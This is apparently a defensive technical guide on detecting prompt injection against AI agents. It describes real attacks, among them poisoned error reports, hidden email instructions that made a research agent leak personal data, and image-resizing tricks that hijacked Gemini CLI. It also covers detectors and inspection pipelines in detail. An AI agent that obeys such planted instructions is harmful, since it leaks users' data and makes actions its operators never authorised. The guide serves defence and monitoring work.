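Tenet also attacked agents through two services that developers use to track faults. Datadog accepts website reports sent with a key that companies routinely leave public, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own AI agent accepted a false report as genuine, then recommended the attacker's "fix" to a coding agent.

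Kaspersky describes an earlier version of the Sentry attack, in which researchers planted false error reports that led agents to install a harmless test package. It says agents at more than a hundred companies contacted the researchers' server. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that EDR and firewalls missed the attack.

Infosecurity Magazine probably overstates the danger of Ghostjacking when it reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure is close to the share of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), but a company is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can change settings or run commands.

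Tenet's report, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), says the agent uses only authorised actions, "so nothing ever trips an alarm". That depends on which alarms a company has set. Companies rarely change their domain settings, so an alert on every change would take little work to review and would catch the Cloudflare attack at its last step.

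Outsiders can write to other security records besides web server logs and error reports. Jeff Brown, an adviser at IANS, also lists firewall logs, intrusion alerts, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets. If the invoice company uses an agent to investigate alerts, that agent needs its own threat table.

### Agents that run in a provider's cloud

The discussion so far has covered agents that run on the company's own computers. But many run on the provider's servers, where the company has no sensors.

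Radware's *ShadowLeak* documents an attack of this kind on a real product. In 2025, Radware, a security company that was also developing a product to protect agents, tested ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account and the web. The researchers sent the account an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in another message and sent them to the researchers' server by opening a URL that contained them. Several earlier versions of the attack had failed, but this one worked every time in repeated tests.

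The data went from OpenAI's servers to the researchers' server without passing through the user's computer or company network, so the company's firewall, web gateway and EDR had nothing to record. DLP at OpenAI's end might also have missed it, because the agent had encoded the personal details before sending them. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. The attack was a demonstration, and Radware names no victims.

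A company that uses such an agent depends on the provider's records. Before connecting the agent to a mailbox, the company should find out whether it can export a log of the agent's tool calls and the web addresses the agent opens. The company can still inspect emails before the agent reads them.

A similar gap can exist on a company's own laptops. Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on their Windows workstation, and every detector they tested on the Windows side missed it.

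### What these tools still catch

An injection can do damage only if it causes some action, and conventional tools record many actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, recommends that companies deploying agents use established controls such as audit logs and monitoring for anomalous behaviour.

These controls should work better for the invoice agent than for a coding agent, because the invoice agent's job is narrow. It has no reason to start a command shell, install software or open a store of saved passwords, so an EDR rule against these actions would cause few false alarms. It might read 50 emails on a busy day, so an alert could trigger if it reads 5,000 in an hour. The SIEM could also flag any payment that follows soon after a change to the supplier's bank details, whoever made the change.

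New outbound destinations are also worth checking, particularly if the agent normally contacts only a few sites. But attackers can use familiar sites. In August 2025, criminals released altered versions of Nx, a set of tools for software developers. According to Kaspersky, the malicious code prompted coding agents already on the victims' computers to search for passwords and keys, then published the results in public repositories on GitHub, which many software companies connect to all day.

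Data loss prevention (DLP) is useful when the data has a recognisable form. Uber searches prompts for passwords and access keys before its employees' coding agents send them to a model. Li and colleagues found that 206 of the 212 credentials this check flagged were real, a precision of 97.2%. Most of the exposures Uber had found earlier were accidental, but the check would also flag credentials if an attacker caused the leak.

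An email filter can act earlier than any of these tools by removing a message before the agent reads it. *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (Loregian, 2026) describes how the security company Darktrace tested its own email product. A customer had asked what would stop an attacker from hiding instructions in a message to the customer's Gemini agent. Darktrace used a free email account to send a message with instructions in white text. The message had no malware, link or attachment and passed the standard validation checks. The filter gave it an anomaly score of 93 out of 100 and moved it to the junk folder.

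In Darktrace's test, the filter detected text that seemed to be written for a machine, along with a free email address, an unknown sender and a reference to payment information. Many legitimate emails from small suppliers to an accounts-payable mailbox share the last three features. Darktrace tested only one email and reports no false-positive rate, so the test shows that a filter can catch such an email, but not how often it would. The instructions were in the email's body text, so the test doesn't cover instructions in a scanned invoice.

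### Joining model traffic to system events

Researchers have begun to link records of a model's replies to records of actions on the computer, so that an investigator can see which reply led to which action.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. Their tool copies messages between the agent and the model just before encryption or just after decryption, so it doesn't need to break the encryption or change the agent. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and its network connections. It then links each action to a model reply using three clues:

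- whether the program that acted descends from the agent's own process
- whether it acted within a fraction of a second of the reply
- whether the reply contains the same file name, web address or command.

A second model checks the combined record for actions that don't fit the task. In the one injection that Zheng and colleagues tested, a coding agent followed a link to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified the sequence as an attack.

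These clues fail if the damage comes later. An agent might create a scheduled job that runs an hour after the agent stops. EDR could record the job and its connection, but not the model reply that led to them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each new prompt a label that spreads to every program the agent starts and every file it writes. Any program that later opens one of those files inherits the label.

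Bao and colleagues tested this on two delayed attacks. In one, a scheduled job opened a connection to the attacker. In the other, an agent saved a malicious instruction in a file, and a separate session followed it later. AgentLoupe traced each attack to the model interaction that started it. For the invoice agent, AgentLoupe could link a false payment next month to the email that planted a note today, if the agent keeps its notes in a local file.

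Both tools slow the agent slightly. The table shows the extra time for three programming tasks:

| Task | AgentSight, measured by its developers | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The delays are small enough for most office work, but the evidence on detection is limited to one injection for AgentSight and two attacks for AgentLoupe. Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or not far enough. None of the three attacks used an image. Both tools would capture a screenshot as encoded image data, so another program would still have to read the words in it. AgentLoupe also cuts off each captured piece of traffic at about 128 KiB, which a screenshot can exceed.

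Uber's system, ADR, has been used much more. Its sensor reads the session records that coding agents store on employees' MacBooks, and reconstructs the sequence of user prompt, model reasoning and tool calls in each session. The sensor runs once an hour, takes 0.182 seconds on average, and has run on more than 7,200 computers. One model screens the sessions, and another investigates the suspicious ones, using company policies, known attack methods and the source code of the tools involved.

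On a benchmark of 302 tasks built by its developers, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. But in daily use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% correctly flagged activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by Uber's security testers, and the remaining 34% were real problems. Many of the false alarms came from long, harmless sessions with large amounts of code.

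An hourly check can also come too late. Li and colleagues found that by the time ADR raised an alert, credentials had often left the company, which is why Uber added the check on outgoing prompts. With the invoice agent, a payment could go through within the hour.

These systems also collect everything employees type to their agents. Uber removes secrets from the records where it can, gives only security staff access and keeps the records for 13 months.

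### Which stage of an attack each tool can observe

The table assumes the agent runs on a computer the company controls. If it runs in a provider's cloud, the company may have only the email filter and whatever logs the provider and the connected applications supply.

| Tool | Hostile content arrives | Model reads it and chooses an action | Agent acts in company systems | Data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
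| Firewall and web gateway | Site and file type; the content too, if the gateway decrypts traffic | Connection to the model provider | Some connections between systems | Destination and amount of data |
| Data loss prevention | Nothing | Confidential data sent to the model, if it can inspect the traffic | Little | Known patterns, unless the agent has encoded the data |
| Endpoint detection | Downloaded files | The agent's process and its connection | Programs, files and commands | Which program connected, and where |
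| Central log analysis | Entries from the gateway and email filter | Nothing, unless the company adds prompt and tool-call logs | Edits, payments and bulk reads, under the user's account | Combined entries from the other tools |
| Email filter | Content and sender of emails | Nothing | Nothing | Outgoing emails, if it scans them |
| System-level tracing | Content, once the harness sends it to the model | Text of requests and replies; images only as data | Actions, linked to the reply that caused them | Connections, linked to the reply that caused them |

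## Inspecting content at the API layer

Conventional monitoring tools record an agent's connections and actions, but they don't check whether the words in an email, web page or picture are an attack. Content inspection at the API layer can add this check. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. Inspection software on that channel decodes what passes between the agent, its tools and the model, and sends each piece to a detector.

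### Four places to put an inspector

When the invoice agent opens an email with a PDF attached, the mail tool returns the message and the file, the harness converts the file into text and page images, and the model provider's servers prepare both for the model. A company can inspect the content at several points along this route.

An inspector in the harness has the most context. It can read the employee's request, the original file, the version prepared for the model and the name of the tool that returned it. It can also stop a tool call before it runs. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source set of inspection tools that Meta uses in production. In one example, a travel agent downloads a review site that contains a hidden instruction. A detector scans the text, and if it finds the instruction, the harness drops the page before the model reads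 it.

Some harnesses also let customers write their own checks. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home-built system that uses hooks in Claude Code, small programs that run before a tool call and can cancel it. Saxton replays a set of test calls through the hooks after every settings change, because more than one settings file can declare hooks.

Inspecting content in the harness requires each agent's developer to build an inspector for that agent. A company that buys a finished agent may have no way to add one.

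A gateway is a server that receives the harness's requests, inspects them and forwards them to the model provider's API. One gateway can cover many agents. It can read nearly everything the model will receive, including the system prompt, the conversation, the tool results and any images sent as data. It also receives the model's replies. If these arrive piece by piece, the gateway has to hold back each tool call until the detector has finished, or the harness may run the call before it has been checked.

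This gateway misses content that a request refers to but doesn't contain. Many model APIs accept an image either as data or as a link for the provider to open. If the harness sends a link, the gateway receives only the web address. The same problem arises when the harness refers to a file it uploaded earlier, or when the provider stores the conversation and the harness sends only the newest message. The gateway also misses the results of any web search that the provider runs.

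The gateway can block some of these features. For an image link, it can download the image, inspect it and send the inspected data in place of the link. If it forwarded the link instead, the website could give the provider a different image from the one the gateway inspected.

Encryption can also prevent a gateway from inspecting content. The gateway can read a request only if the harness sends it directly to the gateway, or if the company's computers accept a certificate that lets the gateway decrypt the traffic. Some programs refuse such certificates. A firewall rule that blocks direct connections to model providers can stop agents from bypassing the gateway.

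The harness often sends the whole conversation at every step, so the gateway receives the same pages repeatedly. If an agent reads one new page at each of 20 steps, the gateway receives 210 pages, counting repeats (1 + 2 + … + 20). The gateway can keep a fingerprint of each item it has inspected and skip exact repeats, so it inspects only 20 pages.

A company can also put a gateway between the agent and its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to AI models. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The gateway can read each tool's description, the arguments the agent sends and the results that come back. It can also save the approved description and block the tool if that description changes, which would help in a case like Kaspersky's finance agent.

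A tool gateway usually doesn't receive the user's request, so its detector can't check whether an instruction fits the task. The detector also misses content from tools built into the harness, such as a file reader, and from MCP servers that run on the agent's computer and exchange data with the harness without using the network. The harness may also convert the content again after the detector has checked it.

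The provider can inspect everything the model receives, including search results, linked images and the results of any resizing. But it has no access to the company's supplier records, and it may not know that this agent should never email a list of payments to anyone. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that the safety systems in providers' APIs give customers limited visibility and control. They are promoting an alternative, but the criticism matters to anyone investigating an incident, because the company has no record of an alert that the provider doesn't share.

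| Place | What it can inspect | What it misses | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | User's request, original files, converted content, tool calls | Content that the provider fetches | The agent's developer |
| Gateway before the model API | Requests and replies, including images sent as data | Images sent as links, files and conversations stored by the provider, searches run by the provider, traffic it can't decrypt | The company's security team |
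| Gateway before tools | Tool descriptions, arguments and results | User's request, built-in tools, MCP servers on the agent's computer, later conversions | The team that manages the tools |
| Model provider | Everything the model receives | The company's records and rules, and actions in company systems | The provider, with whatever settings it offers customers |

A company that writes its own agent should normally start with the harness, then add a model gateway to cover the agents it has bought.

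### Checking whether a product reads images

An inspector can receive an image without reading the words in it. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector in Meta's toolkit, accepts only text. Its documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes the input as a string that the model labels "benign" or "malicious". A harness that uses it needs another program to read any words in images first. By contrast, BrowseSafe-Guard, built by Chen and colleagues, has separate detectors for text and screenshots.

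Buyers may not be able to tell from a product's description whether it reads images. For example, Palo Alto Networks, the company behind Unit 42, advertises a security product with "inline enforcement at both the network and API levels", but this describes only where the product works.

A buyer can use a harmless test to check whether a product reads text in images and tool results. The buyer finds a sentence that the product flags when it is sent as plain text, then sends the same sentence in an image file, a scanned PDF, a linked image and a tool result. The product's log should show the words it extracted from each one. If an entry shows only a file name and "no threat found", the product may have checked for malware without extracting the text.

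### Inspecting the form that the model will receive

Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections, with six instructions for AI assistants in different parts of it. A text extractor kept four and dropped two. In the table below, the "Extracted text" column gives Saxton's results, and the other columns show what a browser would normally produce from the same page.

| Where the instruction was | HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
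|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Block hidden by the page's styling | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alternative text of an image | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the agent uses the accessibility tree but the inspector reads the extracted text, the inspector would miss the instruction in the image's alternative text and flag two instructions the model never receives. If the agent works from screenshots instead, three of the inspector's four alarms would be unnecessary, and the inspector would miss any words inside a photograph.

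An instruction that doesn't reach the model is still evidence that someone has tampered with a page, so it belongs in the log, but it doesn't need to interrupt the agent's work.

Markdown reduces the detection of some injections more than others. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the detection rate by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that posed as user preferences, offered the model new tools or assigned it a new role. The rate fell by only 4 points for injections that openly told the model to ignore earlier instructions.

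The inspector should examine each image at the size the model will receive, because some attacks become legible only after resizing. If the provider shrinks large images, the harness can first shrink them to a size the provider accepts without resizing, so that the inspector and the model receive the same version.

The safest arrangement is to convert the content once, inspect the result and send exactly that result to the model. The harness can compare fingerprints taken at inspection and just before sending to confirm that nothing has changed.

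### The inspection, step by step

1. **Separate the user's instructions from outside content.** The inspector can use the role labels in the API request to do this. The detector should check tool results, files, web pages and saved notes. It should treat the employee's own messages differently, because "Pay this invoice today" is a legitimate instruction when the employee types it. Text that an employee has pasted from a website is harder to handle, because it arrives under the employee's label. A harness could offer a separate box for pasted material.

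2. **Decode attachments and images.** Requests often carry files as long strings of encoded characters, which the inspector has to turn back into files. It should identify each file's type from its contents, since the name may be wrong, and open archives up to a fixed size and depth. It should also record anything it can't open, such as a password-protected PDF.

3. **Extract the text.** For a web page, this includes comments, hidden elements and image descriptions. For a document, it includes the title, author's name and reviewers' comments. For a picture, it means reading the words in it. The inspector should note where each passage came from and whether the model will receive it. It can also compare a PDF's text with the words visible on the page. Scanned documents often have an invisible text layer for searching, but its words should match the visible ones.

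4. **Split long content.** Prompt Guard 2 can read 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words of English, and Meta recommends splitting longer text and scanning the parts in parallel. The parts should overlap, so that an instruction cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. Splitting also increases false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page with *n* segments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues calculate that a rate of 2.5% per segment becomes about 15.5% per page when pages average 6.7 segments.

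5. **Classify each segment.** Some detectors can also use the user's request to judge whether an instruction belongs to the task. The harness shouldn't choose a detector by the language of the page. In 24% of the attacks that Chen and colleagues collected, the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because the injection was in English and the page wasn't.

6. **Decide.** The inspector compares the highest score with a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to run the detector on a sample of the company's harmless content and choose the score that gives an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%. The inspector also needs a rule for content that the detector fails to classify. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify HTML pages, it refused to answer for 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. Another detector, Jev 1.13, couldn't process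 about 12% of the HTML pages, because they were too long. For an agent that makes payments, it is safer to hold unclassified content for a person to check.

7. **Log the result.** The record should cover clean results as well as alerts, because an investigator may later need to find an attack that the detector missed.

An inspector can also check the model's replies. AlignmentCheck, another tool in LlamaFirewall, gives a second model the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and its proposed next action. The second model assesses whether that action serves the goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues leave tool results out of this check so that an injection in a web page can't reach the second model directly.

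### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection gives a language model a small task with a secret answer and checks whether the text under inspection distracts the model from it. The idea first appeared in a social media post, and *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) turned it into a precise method:

1. The detector generates a secret key of seven random characters, such as "qT7mZ2x".
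2. It tells a language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the email or web page under inspection.
4. If the model's output contains the key, the detector labels the text clean. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector labels it an attack.

The key has to be secret and random, because an attacker who knew it could include it in the injection.

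This method works only if the model is easy to distract. A model that resists injections will repeat the key even when the text contains an injection, so the detector will miss the attack. A weak model may fail to repeat the key after reading harmless text, causing a false alarm. In Liu and colleagues' tests on attacks against web agents, known-answer detection with a small 2023 model detected none of the attacks.

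### DataSentinel: training against a simulated attacker

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also uses a secret key but trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections. A model that readily follows injected instructions will omit the key more often, which makes the attack easier to detect.

The training is a game between an attacker and the detector. The attacker looks for text that makes the agent's model carry out the attacker's task while the detector still repeats the key. The detector learns to omit the key when given such text and to repeat it when given harmless text.

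The mathematics uses a loss, ℓ(answer, output), which is small when a model is likely to produce a given answer. For example, if the key is seven tokens long, the loss is −7 × ln(0.9) = 0.74 when the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, and 16.1 when it gives each one 10%.

Let *D(x)* be the detection model's output for a text *x*, and *A(x)* the output of the agent's model. Let *k* be the key and *y* the result the attacker wants. The attacker chooses a text to maximise:

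−ℓ(k, D(attack text)) − α × ℓ(y, A(attack text))

The first term rewards the attacker when the detection model repeats the key, and the second when the agent's model does what the attacker wants. The number α sets the balance between them. The detector's training then minimises:

−average ℓ(k, D(attack texts)) + β × average ℓ(k, D(harmless texts))

The first term trains the detector to drop the key on attacks, and the second trains it to keep the key on harmless text. The number β sets how much weight training gives to avoiding false alarms.

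In each of a fixed number of rounds, the program picks one task to serve as the attacker's and treats the rest as ordinary user tasks. It searches for a connecting phrase that helps the attack succeed, then updates the detection model. The simulated attacker knows the key, which a real attacker wouldn't.

DataSentinel depends on the injection changing the task. Liu, Jia and colleagues report that it is less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. It would probably also miss a false account number in an invoice.

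The detection model is also deliberately easy to hijack, so it should have no tools, and the harness should use its output only to check for the key.

### PromptArmor: asking a model to find and remove the injection

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as the detector. It prompts the model to determine whether a piece of text contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. PromptArmor then removes those words and passes the rest to the agent.

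Their example resembles the invoice agent. A user asks a banking agent to make a payment based on the most recent transaction, and an attacker has placed an instruction in the transaction history. The detector finds two separate instructions, removes the attacker's, and lets the agent complete the payment.

The model's copy of the injection may differ from the original in spaces or punctuation. The program therefore searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them. Removing the match could also delete harmless text between the words, so the inspector should keep the original content.

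PromptArmor's main advantage is that its detector can use the user's task as context. "Send the report to this address" might be harmless in one task and an attack in another. The developer can also change the detector's instructions without training a new model.

Shi and colleagues found that simple prompts detected injections poorly, and that larger Qwen3 models were generally better detectors than smaller ones. The detector can be the same model that runs the agent. Attackers achieved 55% of their goals against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent, but GPT-4.1 found nearly all the same injections when asked to look for them.

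The detector still has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate the detector too. Each check also requires another call to a large model, which adds cost and delay.

### Prompt Guard 2: a small trained classifier

Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that takes up to 512 tokens of text and outputs a score for how likely the text is to be malicious. Chennabasappa and colleagues trained it on known attacks, new synthetic attacks, harmless web pages and ordinary user prompts. The training also discourages overconfident predictions, to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text.

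It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the learned numbers in the model). On an A100, a data-centre chip, the larger model takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller one takes about 19. Both can run on an ordinary processor. The larger model covers several languages, while the smaller one works best in English.

The first version of Prompt Guard was designed to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal. This caused too many false alarms, because the classifier wasn't given the user's request. The developers narrowed the second version to explicit techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions or imitating the markers that separate parts of a prompt. The new version would probably let through a polite email saying that a supplier's bank details have changed.

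### BrowseSafe-Guard: learning from matched pages

Web pages contain many harmless instructions, such as "Enter your account number" and "Click here to continue", which a detector has to distinguish from hostile ones. A detector may also learn to recognise forums rather than attacks if most of the attacked pages in its training data are forums and most of the clean ones are news sites.

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on pairs of pages that differ only in the injection, so the detector can't use topic, layout or harmless instructions to tell them apart. The text detector has 0.8 billion parameters and gives each page a score, *f*. Scores above zero mean an attack is more likely than not.

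For an attacked page *x⁺* and its clean copy *x⁻*, the training minimises this loss:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or uncertain classifications. The part in square brackets trains the detector to give the attacked page a high score and the clean page a low one. The last part adds a penalty that shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the clean page's, which encourages a gap of at least *m*, the margin. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. For the text detector, *m* is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

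The three penalties are:

- BCE(f, 1) = ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ)
- BCE(f, 0) = ln(1 + eᶠ)
- Softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ)

Suppose a pair consists of a supplier's help page with an injection and the same page without it. Early in training, the detector might give them scores of 2 and 1, which correspond to attack probabilities of 88% and 73%, so it would wrongly flag the clean page. Later in training, the scores might be 3 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 12%.

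| Part of the loss | Early: scores 2 and 1 | Later: scores 3 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| BCE for the attacked page | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| BCE for the clean page | 1.313 | 0.127 |
| Half their sum | 0.720 | 0.088 |
| Softplus of the margin comparison | 0.474 | 0.011 |
| Softplus × 0.75 | 0.356 | 0.008 |
| **Total loss** | **1.076** | **0.096** |

Most of the early loss comes from the clean page, so training lowers that page's score. The comparison also pushes the two scores apart. If the detector had learned only to recognise supplier pages, it would give both pages the same score, and the comparison would add 0.731 to the loss whatever that score was.

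Chen and colleagues train the text detector on the section around each injection and the matching section of the clean page. In use, the location of any injection is unknown, so the detector scores the whole page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score as the page's score. Chen and colleagues set separate thresholds for HTML, Markdown and the accessibility tree, using pages held back from training.

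The text detector takes 81 to 213 milliseconds per page, depending on the format. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented chip, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested. The invoice company could run a small classifier on everything the agent reads, and add a prompted model only for content that could lead to a payment or a change of bank details.

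### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to process the morning's invoices. One email from an unknown sender has a one-page PDF attached. The harness has an inspector with a small text classifier, and the company has set the alert threshold at 0.8. The scores and other details below are invented.

1. The mail tool returns the email and the PDF. The inspector marks both as outside content and keeps them separate from the employee's request.
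2. It opens the PDF and finds 1,180 tokens of text. The harness also turns the page into an image, because the model will receive both forms.
3. The inspector reads the words in the image. They match most of the PDF's text, but one passage in white type is missing from the image. It tells automated systems to replace the supplier's account number.
4. The inspector splits the PDF's text into three overlapping windows, covering tokens 1–512, 385–896 and 769–1,180. It splits the words from the image in the same way, and the email fits in one window.
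5. The classifier gives the PDF's windows scores of −3.2, −2.7 and 2.4. The email scores −2.9, and the three windows of words from the image score −3.5, −3.1 and −3.3.
6. The highest score, 2.4, is above the threshold. The inspector withholds the PDF in both forms and gives the model a notice in its place, much as Chen and colleagues did with flagged web pages.
7. The model reads the notice and reports that the invoice needs a person's attention. The inspector saves this record:

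| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Agent, task and step | Invoice agent, task 88213, step 6 |
| User | Employee 3051 |
| Source | PDF attached to an email from outside the company; message ID and sender's address |
| Tool | Read attachment |
| Forms prepared for the model | Text, 1,180 tokens; image, 1,240 × 1,754 pixels |
| Fingerprints | One for the original file and one for each prepared form |
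| Detector | Name, version and threshold (0.8) |
| Scores | PDF text: −3.2, −2.7, 2.4; email: −2.9; words in image: −3.5, −3.1, −3.3 |
| Location of the alert | PDF text, tokens 769–1,180 |
| Other finding | Passage in the PDF's text has no visible match on the page |
| Content not inspected | None |
| Decision | PDF withheld; notice sent to the model |
| Agent's next action | Asked for human review; no payment or edit |
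| Stored content | Flagged passage, encrypted, for deletion after 30 days |

Without the "Content not inspected" field, a reader who saw "clean" in the log could assume that everything in the email had been checked, even if it had contained a linked image that the inspector didn't open. The detector's version also matters, because an investigator may want to know whether a newer version would have caught an attack that got through.

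The inspector would have missed this injection if it had examined only the page image. It would have caught the injection from the PDF's text alone, but it could then have missed one written in a photograph on the same page.

### The privacy cost

To find hostile content, an inspector also has to read the harmless content. For the invoice agent, this includes employees' requests, suppliers' prices and bank details, and everything else in the shared mailbox. Screenshots can also include employees' private messages. A gateway collects this material from every agent it covers, so an intruder who got into its records could learn a great deal about the company.

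The choice of detector affects who receives the content. A company can run Prompt Guard 2 on its own computers. If it uses PromptArmor with an outside provider's model, that provider receives the content too, even if the agent uses a different company's model. A security company that hosts the detector would also receive the content.

Removing identifying details from stored content is difficult. Chen and colleagues built their collection mainly from pages that a deployed browser agent had read, starting with more than 1.1 million candidates. They first masked personal information with a specialised model. Another model then replaced names, addresses, brands and other identifying details in the 58,036 pages that appeared to contain injections. A further model checked the rewritten pages, and people reviewed about a tenth of them. After three rounds, nearly 10,000 pages still failed the checks,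 which also covered realism, and the researchers discarded them.

A company that needs only a security log can avoid much of this work by storing less. For clean content, the log can keep the source, scores and fingerprints but not the text. The fingerprints should use a secret key, because otherwise someone could identify a short item, such as an account number, by computing the fingerprint of every possible value. For alerts, the log can keep the flagged passage and a little of the surrounding text.

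Storing less makes missed attacks harder to investigate. A fingerprint can confirm that two files are identical, but nobody can recover a web page from it or run a new detector on it, and the original page may have changed by the time someone investigates. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full content, keep it for a week or two, and require a second person's approval to open it. After that, the company can delete the content and keep only the shorter record.

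The stored injections also remain dangerous to other agents. If the company uses an AI agent to review its security alerts, that agent could follow an instruction in a flagged passage, as in the Ghostjacking attack. The log should keep flagged text separate from the other fields, and any agent that reads the log should have no tools that can change settings, send messages or make payments.

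## Finding instructions written inside images and screenshots

Instructions in an image may be as obvious as a banner across the top of a website or too pale for a person to notice. A filter that checks only text input will miss both.

When the harness sends a picture as data, a filter that looks for suspicious sentences receives only encoded characters. A PNG file, for example, becomes a string that begins "iVBORw0KGgo" and contains no readable sentences. The filter would therefore pass even a picture that openly addresses payment agents in large black letters.

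### Text that people miss and models can read

The faint blue words that Brave's researchers used against Comet show that a model can read text a person would overlook. Some models can read fainter text than others. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) put injected text into document images and varied its contrast with the background. At the highest contrast, 47% of attacks succeeded against each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and at the lowest contrast none did. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate fell only from 85% to 77%. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore need to retest its image inspection, because the new model may read text the old one couldn't.

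Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the words in a picture into text, can also miss words that the model reads. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports on a set of attacks that the security company DeepKeep calls InkJect. DeepKeep found that OCR-based scanners missed some faint or distorted text that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 could still read.

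In one of DeepKeep's tests, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, using a public code repository that contained an altered image. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which would have let the attacker into the site. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and Davison gives no success rates. The findings show that OCR and models can read the same image differently, but not how often they do.

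### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many systems shrink a large image before a model reads it. If a program shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 and keeps its proportions, one pixel replaces each block of 16. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the others.

The grid below shows the same process on a tiny scale, with # for a dark pixel and a dot for a light one. The program keeps the top-left pixel of every two-by-two block.

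```
Original          Reduced copy

# . # . # .       # # #
. . . . . .       . # .
. . # . . .       . # .
. . . . . .
. . # . . .
. . . . . .
```

The original has five separate specks among 36 pixels. In the reduced copy they join into a letter T. With a larger reduction the specks would be further apart, so a person would find it harder to see a pattern in the original.

Other methods mix several pixels to make each new one. A plain average of each block would make the T pale grey on white, with a brightness of about 191 out of 255. But bicubic resizing, a common method, combines 16 nearby pixels and gives some much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate changes on those pixels.

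In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this effect against real products, including Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*). A user gave the agent a harmless-looking image. The reduced copy, which the user never saw, contained instructions. The agent followed them and sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address.

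The attack also worked on:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, which displayed the original image while the model received the reduced one
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

The calendar theft depended on a permission setting as well as the image. The agent used an MCP server from Zapier, a service that connects applications, and Zapier's default configuration set Gemini CLI to approve every tool call without asking the user. According to a news summary by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arises only when a user turns off a safeguard, and Gemini CLI's default configuration isn't vulnerable. The two accounts are compatible because the automatic approval was Zapier's default, not Google's. Google's response addresses the theft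 but not the difference between the image on the screen and the image the model received.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that, after an April update, Gemini CLI now requires users to mark a folder as trusted before the program reads configuration files from it. The update fixes a flaw in which an attacker plants a configuration file, but it doesn't address image resizing. A company that relies on any of these products should ask the vendor what image size the model receives and whether users can view the resized image.

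Trail of Bits recommends rejecting images above a fixed size instead of resizing them. If a product has to resize images, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. Switching resizing methods is a weak defence, because attackers can prepare images for many methods. The company most strongly recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can lead to a sensitive tool call.

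A preview won't protect an invoice agent that runs unattended, so its harness has to do the resizing and checking instead.

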